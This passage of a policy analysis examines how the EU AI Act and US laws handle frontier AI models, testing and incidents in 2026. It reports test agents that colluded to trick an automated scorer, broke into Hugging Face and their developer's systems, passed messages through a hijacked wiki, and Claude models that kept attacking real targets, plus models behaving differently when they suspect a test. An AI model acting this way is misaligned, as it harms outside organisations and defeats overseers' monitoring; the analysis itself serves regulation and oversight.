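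Congress could also combine the two rules. Automated benchmarks usually take far less time than red-teaming, so they could sort new models within days. Developers could release a model that scored no higher than those already on sale once the deadline passed, while a model that crossed a danger threshold would have to wait for a full review. The NSA's benchmarks might work for the initial sorting, at least for hacking, but developers could plan for the threshold only if the government disclosed it.

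## The EU's rules for general-purpose models and incidents during testing

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to test the most capable AI models, fine their developers and order a model off the EU market, while the US Congress is still debating powers of this kind. The postponement of the high-risk rules doesn't affect this part of the AI Act. But its first major use concerns AI agents that broke into outside organisations while their developers were testing them, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers tests.

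### Duties on the most capable models

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can perform many tasks and be built into many products. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can designate other models as having it.

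The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of risks, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out the last two.

A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission endorsed in 2025, turns the four main duties into steps.

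| Duty in the Act | What a developer that signs the Code does |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Runs lighter tests at chosen points during development and a full assessment before release, usually with outside evaluators |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Defines acceptable levels of risk in advance, continues only if the model stays within them, and sends the AI Office a report on the model |
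| Report serious incidents | Reports a cybersecurity breach within 5 days, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15 |
| Keep the model secure | Protects the weights and the computers that hold them against thieves and disloyal staff |

Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted the Code. Most leading Western laboratories signed it, but Meta did not, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but has to show in some other way that it meets them.

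The developer still makes most of the judgements. It decides how much risk is acceptable, arranges the tests and chooses whether to release the model. The AI Office receives a report but doesn't approve anything. This is closer to how the developer of a CV screener assesses its own product than to how the FDA licenses medical devices, although an authority can step in much more forcefully afterwards.

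The rules accommodate frequent updates fairly well. According to Commission guidelines quoted by PPC Land, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage in which it learns from huge amounts of data, and includes everything the provider later does to it. A new version built on the same pre-training is therefore legally the same model. The provider must keep the risk assessment up to date but doesn't have to start a new one, and can release each version without waiting for permission.

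### Strong powers and a small staff

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the AI Office's four main powers article by article. The Office can demand documents and information. It can evaluate a model itself or have experts do so, and require the access needed. The Commission can then order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. As under the high-risk rules, it can also fine a large company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

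For the largest developers, that is far more than California can demand for a breach of SB 53. Refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is also "finable on its own", Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web.

Orders to restrict or recall a model will probably be rare. Before issuing one, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. This gives developers more chance to respond than Anthropic had when the US Commerce Department restricted its models in June. The process also takes longer, so a model that is already causing harm could cause more before the Commission restricts it.

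The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent its first information requests to more than 30 providers, so the unit has roughly one person per provider. It can get help from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission also plans to draw on specialised AI safety firms. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both.

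Access to models used to depend on developers' goodwill. According to The Next Web, the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June. The new powers should shorten such waits, but they don't provide the specialists needed to test the models. Small staffs also have to choose which risks to focus on. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, told Bertuzzi that the Commission shouldn't neglect fundamental rights by spending all its enforcement resources on hacking and loss of control.

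The EU also faces political pressure from the United States. Most developers of the most capable models are American, and President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models' hacking ability with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking and launched tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone in an isolated test environment.

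METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. Some exercises were impossible because of design mistakes, and agents given these exercises looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July. The agents' main purpose seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them.

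The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure.

An internal OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

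METR's account is the best independent evidence about how the agents behaved, but it has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to often unreliable AI agents. They agreed on the scope with OpenAI, which could remove confidential information. METR says the report notes any other removals that were important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It also admits that, when editing the report, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. The investigation didn't cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, so the findings don't settle whether the company was careless, as California alleges in its suit.

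### Three break-ins by Claude models

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. In the most serious case, the model obtained passwords and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data.

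Claude could reach the internet because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown software flaw to get out. The Claude models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic therefore regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure to align the models.

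That explanation covers only part of what happened. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, recognised that its target was real and continued the attack. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but reasoned its way back to believing that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

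Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion. If the company had not looked, the break-ins might never have been discovered.

### Does a law about the market cover a test?

Most of the Act's duties depend on "placing on the market", which means making a model available in the EU for the first time. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service. OpenAI says the main model in the attack was internal and never released.

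The case against applying the Act starts from this wording. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026)). He thinks it is a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent has escaped from a test. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably also falls outside the reporting duty, because that duty depends on market access. The definition of a general-purpose model also supports this view, since it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

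A Commission official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

The comparison is a good argument for such a rule, but weaker evidence that the Act contains one. Article 2(8) excludes testing before release from the Act and makes no exception for tests that go wrong. It does keep "testing in real world conditions" within the law, but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to collect data, and nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to attack Hugging Face.

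Another argument is that the duties begin well before release. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says providers must notify the Commission when they are developing a model with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says the obligations run from the start of pre-training. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says these models should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations.

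These passages can also be read more narrowly, as requiring a company that sells a model to have developed it carefully, but not covering a model that the company never sells. The same recital excludes models used before release solely for research and development, and a recital can't override an article in any case. Developers that sign the Code promise to continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable, but this promise is voluntary and doesn't extend the law's scope.

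A third possibility is that a company may bring an unreleased model under the Act by using it for its own work. Pistillo (2025) examines this in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* and treats the whole question as open. The Act covers systems that a provider puts into service for its own use in the EU, and may also cover a system whose output people use there. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, reads the testing exemption as ending when any deployment begins, whether inside or outside the company. On that reading, the Act might cover an unreleased model that wrote software for OpenAI's European staff, but probably not one that was only taking a hacking test.

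The Commission's strongest case probably concerns models already on sale. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, points out that it was available in Europe, so OpenAI had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, but a small share doesn't necessarily rule out a breach. If the internal model got into computers that also held a model on sale, the Commission could argue that OpenAI failed to secure the released model, whether or not the Act covers the test itself.

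The answer may differ between Anthropic's incidents. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 have both been released to customers, but the Commission would need to know whether each test took place before or after release. The third model was still internal.

Timing is a further obstacle to fines. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's power to punish breaches began in August 2026, after the incidents. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that, after that date, a company had reported late, given incomplete answers or left security faults uncorrected.

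### From the first requests to possible investigations

The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. It issued its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which covers evaluation, risk reduction, incidents and security. According to Cornelißen, some requests concerned safety and others copyright and transparency, and most went to companies that weren't yet in informal contact with the AI Office.

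A different incident produced the first known report to the Commission. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had occupied a disused German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts there, using it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission would not say when the report had arrived, although the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It is unclear which deadline applied, because the agents had stolen nothing and done no measurable damage. An agent that evades its developer's control without causing harm can therefore lack a clear deadline under the Code, even though regulators would want to know about it early.

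On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on Euronews. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. One of the security questions was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

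In November, the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to the news site Rapporteur, as summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied to the Commission, but their replies are not public. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a 4 December Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

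Nearly five months after the attack, the EU had sent questions but opened no formal case. That is slow compared with the pace of releases, since OpenAI already had a newer flagship, GPT-6 Astra, by September. But it is reasonably quick for an office that gained its powers in August and faces an unsettled legal question. The delay matters less than it would in a review of a single model, because the Commission is asking how the companies isolate, monitor and report on their tests, and those practices carry over from one model to the next.

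### Starting before release

The incidents show that testing rules that start at release may not cover the tests themselves. Capability tests leave out a model's usual safeguards, so a law that requires thorough tests before release also requires somebody to run the model in its most dangerous form. Stricter testing could increase the danger if nobody sets rules for the test environment.

The gap widens when developers use models internally before releasing them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release, and that companies increasingly use their own models to develop the next ones. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect developers' best internal models to be more capable than those the public can use, and sometimes to have fewer safeguards. If they are right, a government that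 looks only at released models will know less about the most capable models than about weaker ones.

There are several earlier points at which a duty could start.

| Starting point | Would it have covered the July attack? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Only the part played by GPT-5.6 Sol | Misses the newest models |
| First use inside the company | Perhaps, if the internal model was also doing ordinary work | Use and testing are hard to separate |
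| A test of dangerous abilities without safeguards | Yes | Developers may run fewer tests |
| The start of a large training run | Yes, if the run was above the threshold | Covers much harmless research, and the threshold goes out of date |
| A serious incident at any stage | Yes, but only afterwards | Somebody has to notice the incident |

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report on unreleased models at regular intervals instead of only around a launch, and to report unexpected dangerous abilities or security failures even if nobody has been hurt. They would let an agency update the list of reportable events. Küsters proposes that the European Commission clarify how to report incidents from pre-release tests, through the Code, new guidance or a separate scheme. He points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. Clem Delangue,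 the head of Hugging Face, wants a law that makes companies publish records of what their engineers asked and what the agents did.

Developers would still write the reports, even if the reports improved. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders from November, in which the AI researcher Stuart Russell and other signatories argue that the EU should be able to verify companies' claims about their computing power and test results. California's AB 1 and SB 27 would go further and give the state some control over internal use.

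The main argument for leaving research alone is that most of it is harmless and changes daily. If every experiment needed a filing, a university or small company would spend much of its time on paperwork, and officials would receive thousands of reports about models that nobody uses. Rules on testing could also discourage testing. Anthropic found its three incidents because it chose to search for them, and a company that expects a large fine for each discovery has a reason not to search. To reduce this problem, Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum standards for risk assessment, so that a company can't avoid a report by assessing less, and allowing anonymous or combined reports for some purposes.

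A duty limited to dangerous tests would avoid much of the burden, because few developers give highly capable hacking agents thousands of attempts with the safeguards off. A law could require those that do to check every route to the internet beforehand, monitor the agents while they work, stop when an alarm goes off and report any escape. Anthropic says that checking internet access and watching the logs in real time could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. This rule would need fewer revisions than a list of test questions because it concerns the test environment, though the isolation would have to become stronger as models get better at breaking it.

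The EU would have trouble enforcing this rule directly because much of the testing takes place in the United States. But it controls access to its own market, so it could require any company that sells a frontier model in Europe to contain its dangerous tests and report escapes by all its models, including those the company never plans to release. That would probably need an amendment to Article 2(8), and the last set of amendments to the Act took about eight months from proposal to entry into force.

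## Whether the rules kept pace, compared across the cases

Eight months is quick for an amendment to a European law, but Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in five months, from 9 June to 9 November 2026, with Fable 5.1 in between. This pace causes much bigger problems for some of the seven regimes than for others, depending on what their rules are tied to and who has to apply them.

| Regime | What triggers the duty | Who judges | When the product changes | Sanction | Time to make the rule; time to review a product |
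|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British financial sandbox | A firm's own application | The FCA | The firm may test only what it agreed with the FCA | The FCA's ordinary penalties, unless it has promised not to act | Opened in 2016; 10 to 15 weeks to get in, then about six months of testing |
| EU high-risk rules | Intended use, such as recruitment | Usually the provider | New self-assessment after a substantial modification | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; withdrawal | 80 months; no official review in most cases |
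| US medical devices | Intended medical use | The FDA | New application, unless an authorised plan covers the change | No sale without permission; seizure | 68 months for the guidance on planned changes; 90 days for most devices |
| Chinese filing | Offering generative AI to the public | The CAC and its provincial offices | The company tests again and reports changes | Blocked launch; removal from app stores; suspension | 4 months; about 2 to 6 months |
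| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations | The developer | The developer decides whether a new report is due | Fine of up to $1 million per violation | 12 months; no review |
| US federal testing | Hacking ability, by a classified measure | The government tests, the developer decides | The developer may offer the new version | None in the framework; export controls in June 2026 | 2 months; up to 30 days |
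| EU general-purpose rules | More than 10^25 training operations, or designation | The developer; the Commission can step in | The developer updates its risk assessment | Fine of up to 3% of turnover; withdrawal | 64 months until the Commission could enforce them; no official approval |

### Time to make a rule and time to review a model

The times in the last column don't all start from the same point. The EU's 80 months run from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to the first high-risk duties in December 2027, whereas China's four months exclude the work officials did before publishing a draft. California's 12 months become almost two years if you include the bill that Newsom vetoed. Legislators added the EU's general-purpose rules during negotiations after the 2021 proposal, so 64 months overstates how long those rules took.

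Even so, the differences are too large to be explained by how they were measured. The fastest regimes saved time by leaving the difficult technical content until later or to others. California left it to the developers, the US framework covers only hacking, and China issued its detailed test criteria about six months after the Measures took effect. The EU wanted its technical standards ready first, but they were late.

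At Anthropic's recent pace of about one new version every 11 weeks, a developer could release about 32 versions in 80 months. Such frequent releases are less of a problem for the AI Act's high-risk rules, because those rules depend on a product's purpose and not on the model inside it. Slow rule-making does the most damage to rules that contain a technical number or a list of tests.

Review time matters in a different way because it applies to every model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September, so the five months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 contained two product cycles. A 30-day review, the longest that the US framework allows, would take up this much of them:

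| Period | Length | Share taken by a 30-day review |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 84 days | 36% |
| Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 | 69 days | 43% |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, if 5.1 needs no review | 153 days | 20% |

These shares exaggerate the delay. If testers have enough staff to start on each model immediately, a 30-day review means customers get each model 30 days later, but it doesn't lengthen the gaps between releases, so progress continues at the same rate. With a six-month review, the upper estimate for China, a developer would have two successors ready before the first model was approved.

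A review can also run while the developer finishes the product. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. METR's summary (2026) dates its observations to 23 September, 47 days before the release, so a 30-day review that began that day would have ended 17 days before the release. But METR had an early version of the model. If a developer keeps training after testing begins, customers receive something slightly different from what the testers saw, and someone must decide how much difference is acceptable.

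### A computing threshold that models can pass under

California, New York and Illinois apply their frontier laws to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the federal FRONTIER Act would use the same threshold. In early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, co-founder and chief architect of Anthropic, cast doubt on that threshold by writing that most Claude models released that year had used less, including some that advanced the frontier, and that people often overestimate how much computing power Claude models need, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that the figure includes the later stages of training.

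Anthropic didn't say which models were below the threshold. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement doesn't rule out Fable and Mythos having exceeded it. He guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that several Opus models, the next tier down, took fewer than 10^26. Kodama and Chen explain that SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained or begun training at least one model above the threshold, so if Nesov is right, the law still covers Anthropic as a company. But developers must publish a report with a new model only if it is a frontier model, so Anthropic could legally have released those Opus models without one.

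The threshold will cover fewer models as training methods improve. Nesov estimates that methods available since 2026 make training about three times as efficient in its use of computing power. By his figures, a company could now train a model as capable as Fable 5 with about 10^26 operations, which is at the threshold. One more improvement of that size would reduce the requirement to about 3.3 × 10^25, and a company that had never used more than that to train a model would have no duties under the three state laws. These are one commenter's guesses, and the improvement may come more slowly, but the guesses are consistent with what McCandlish disclosed.

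The EU's rule should last longer. Its threshold is ten times lower, so by the same arithmetic it would take three more such improvements before a model like Fable 5 fell below it. The Commission can also designate models that are under the threshold. New York's new office can update the definitions in its law, while California's officials can only recommend a change. Lowering the threshold regularly would be the simplest fix, but a threshold low enough to cover every efficient and dangerous model would also cover many harmless ones.

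One possible replacement is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss generally means a more capable model, however much computing power went into it. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. He meant this as a commitment by developers, but a legislature could use the same measure to decide which models a law covers.

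Loss has weaknesses as a legal trigger. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Loss figures from different laboratories are also hard to compare. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a developer could cheat, for example with a model that never used the letter Z. It would be worse at predicting ordinary text, and so might stay outside the law, but could still be extremely capable. They still think a limit on loss would be useful alongside other measures.

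A law could instead refer directly to dangerous abilities, as the US testing framework does for hacking. This fits the law's purpose best, but people may disagree about whether a model has crossed the line. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for models that could automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. If a legal duty had depended on the threshold, lawyers would now be arguing about whether it applied to those models. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, warned in 2025 that capability tests were not on track to fill the role that such rules give them.

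Applying the law to companies may be more practical. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power between research, customers and other uses, and that an independent auditor verify the figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests publishing similar data, along with the share of AI research that AI itself performs. A legislature could then cover every model made by a company that uses more than a set amount of computing power on research, regardless of what went into each model. This would miss a small team with an unusually efficient method, so the law would still need to include a power like the Commission's to designate particular models.

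### A passed test and behaviour in use

Even if a law covers the right models, the test it requires may not reveal how they will behave. One possible reason is evaluation awareness, which is when a model thinks, rightly or wrongly, that it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported on 2 December that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

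A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. Anthropic's automated audits came closer to measuring an effect by checking signals inside the model for signs that it was treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the result as 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

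A made-up example shows why the size of the effect matters. Suppose an AI agent breaks its instructions in 0.5% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 6% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, testers will measure a failure rate of about 0.7%, and the agent will pass a legal limit of 1%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of tasks after release, its failure rate will rise to about 5.5%. More test runs wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would only measure the 0.7% more precisely.

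Suspicion of a test can also make a model less careful, so the error can run in either direction. One of the Claude models that broke into real companies' systems during tests had wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. Testers could try to measure the effect by comparing runs with and without suspicion. At a 96% rate of suspicion, a thousand runs would include only about 40 without it, and those might involve unusual tasks.

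Newer Claude models have behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because the models were trained better or because they recognised the tests. A regulator relying on these scores would have to choose between the explanations without knowing how much each contributed.

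The EU's Code of Practice partly addresses evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026) explains that the Code requires scientific rigour, methods that reduce the risk of a model deceiving its testers, and safety margins for uncertainty. But nobody can set a sensible margin for evaluation awareness until its effect on models' behaviour has been measured.

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report was also guarded. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment from "very low" to "low" as of July, after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with "low" as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on alignment training or safeguards, and called the report "far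 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That conclusion could go out of date quickly, because a model that is safe mainly because it lacks ability may have a more capable successor within weeks. The review appeared on 20 October, about three months after the date the risk report covered. Anthropic had released one new top model between those dates, and it released another 20 days after the review. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, since they read only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

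Tests of ability are becoming too easy. In its June 2026 evaluation of Mythos 5, METR used 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It relied partly on earlier trends and a little information from Anthropic instead. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in the title of METR's latest update on abilities relevant to AI research that these are becoming harder to measure. A law that requires a model to score below a danger level needs a test that the model can still fail.

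### How many testers the releases need

The EU's Code recommends that evaluators have at least 20 business days with a model before release, according to Kodama and Chen. METR had ten for its preliminary look at Mythos 5.1. It also received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, according to METR's summary of the evaluation (2026). The shorter period doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic broke the Code, because the 20 days are a recommendation, other evaluators may have had longer, and the Code doesn't require outside testing of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

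By a rough calculation, full reviews of new top models would take about 52 full-time staff. If five developers each released a new top model as often as Anthropic did between June and November, there would be about 24 a year in total. If six people spent 20 days reviewing each model for one kind of risk, the work would take 2,880 working days a year, or about 13 full-time staff. The Code asks developers to assess four kinds of risk (weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control), and each needs different specialists, so the total is four times that. This is more than the 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit when its powers took effect, but small by government standards. Finding the specialists is probably harder than paying for the posts.

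The calculation assumes that testing never stops. In 2026, after AI agents acted against real people during one of its hacking tests, UK AISI paused its highest-risk evaluations of this kind. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most of its testing around 1 October, after tightening controls on internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reconsidering how it designs tests. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, apparently during the pause. If the law had made release depend on a single public laboratory, officials would have had to either delay the model or approve it without the most demanding tests.

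Money and access affect what testers can find as well as how many models they can cover. METR evaluated Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, so it didn't depend on a fee from Anthropic but had to find the staff time elsewhere. Its access has since improved. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same internal access as its own risk assessors, along with company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

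Testers have better access, but the public still doesn't learn everything they do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Readers have to trust those conclusions as they would a company's audited accounts, but without the laws that govern auditors.

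### Five remedies and what could go wrong with them

A legislature can write a general duty into law and leave the details to standards that change more often. China's monthly question banks work this way, as do the safety frameworks in California. But whoever can update a standard quickly can also weaken it quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes a critic's charge that the company's revised safety policy abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary flexibility. He may be right that a rigid promise would have been a mistake, but a law that relies on such promises becomes weaker whenever the company loosens them. A legislature could reduce this risk by letting stricter standards take effect at once and delaying looser ones until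 a public body has examined them.

Approving changes in advance, as the FDA does, would save testers from examining every version, but only where the changes are foreseeable. METR judged Mythos 5.2 a "substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, though they came only 69 days apart and the version numbers suggest a minor update. Advance approval might suit changes to safeguards, price or speed, but after substantial new training, regulators would be approving abilities that nobody has seen yet.

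Automated tests can run on every version within days, so they are an obvious help to a small staff. Anthropic already uses AI to conduct and score its audits. But a model could learn to recognise a fixed set of automated tests more easily than other kinds, and developers may train on similar tasks without meaning to cheat. A grader built on a language model can also share the faults of the model it grades. METR wrote that it would need to develop more hard tasks before testing alone could establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities, and making those tasks still takes skilled people. Automation therefore helps most with routine comparisons between versions and least with abilities that have only just appeared.

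Private evaluators could add specialists faster than a civil service can hire them. Amodei has compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR lacks independence and staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's staff.

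Gyges wrote a month before METR received its wider access, but that access still exists because Anthropic chose to grant it. State accreditation could fix this dependence by giving evaluators a legal right of entry and forbidding companies to dismiss them over an unwelcome finding. It would do less about personal ties, because people who can test frontier models have often worked with those who build them. Evaluators would also still have an incentive to please a paying client, unless the state assigned them, as California's AB 1 proposes.

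Monitoring a model after release avoids some of the weaknesses of tests because it covers real use. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR said it would have been less confident that the risk was very low if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without major incidents. A regulator could use the same kind of evidence by allowing a model's release to only a few customers at first and widening access if nothing went wrong.

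However, a few weeks without incidents are weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster, and monitoring can record a harm only after somebody has suffered it. Monitoring may also become less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in UK AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let people catch an AI agent misbehaving are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Official reports can also arrive late for a product that changes this often. The EU's Code gives a developer up to 60 days after resolving an incident to file its final report, only nine days less than Anthropic took to replace Fable 5.1.

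## What strict rules cost research and innovation

Better tests and more testers would make strict rules easier to enforce, but the rules would still have drawbacks. A rule can slow research by limiting what a laboratory may train or try, or slow release by keeping a finished model from customers. It can also reduce the income that funds later research. Most of the laws now in force concern release, but people on both sides of the debate often assume that delaying a product also delays research.

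### What the AI Act leaves alone

The AI Act contains two research exemptions. Article 2(6) covers systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8), which was at issue in the Hugging Face case, exempts work before release and so also helps companies. According to the preamble, reproduced in *Article 2 Scope* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Act "should not undermine research and development activity". The changes of July 2026 left both exemptions as they were, according to the amended text in the same source.

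Article 2(6) exempts AI only if its "sole" purpose is scientific research and development. A model that a university builds only to help its own biologists study proteins is exempt, but a general assistant that the biologists share with the accounts department probably isn't, because the preamble keeps other systems under the Act even if people use them for research.

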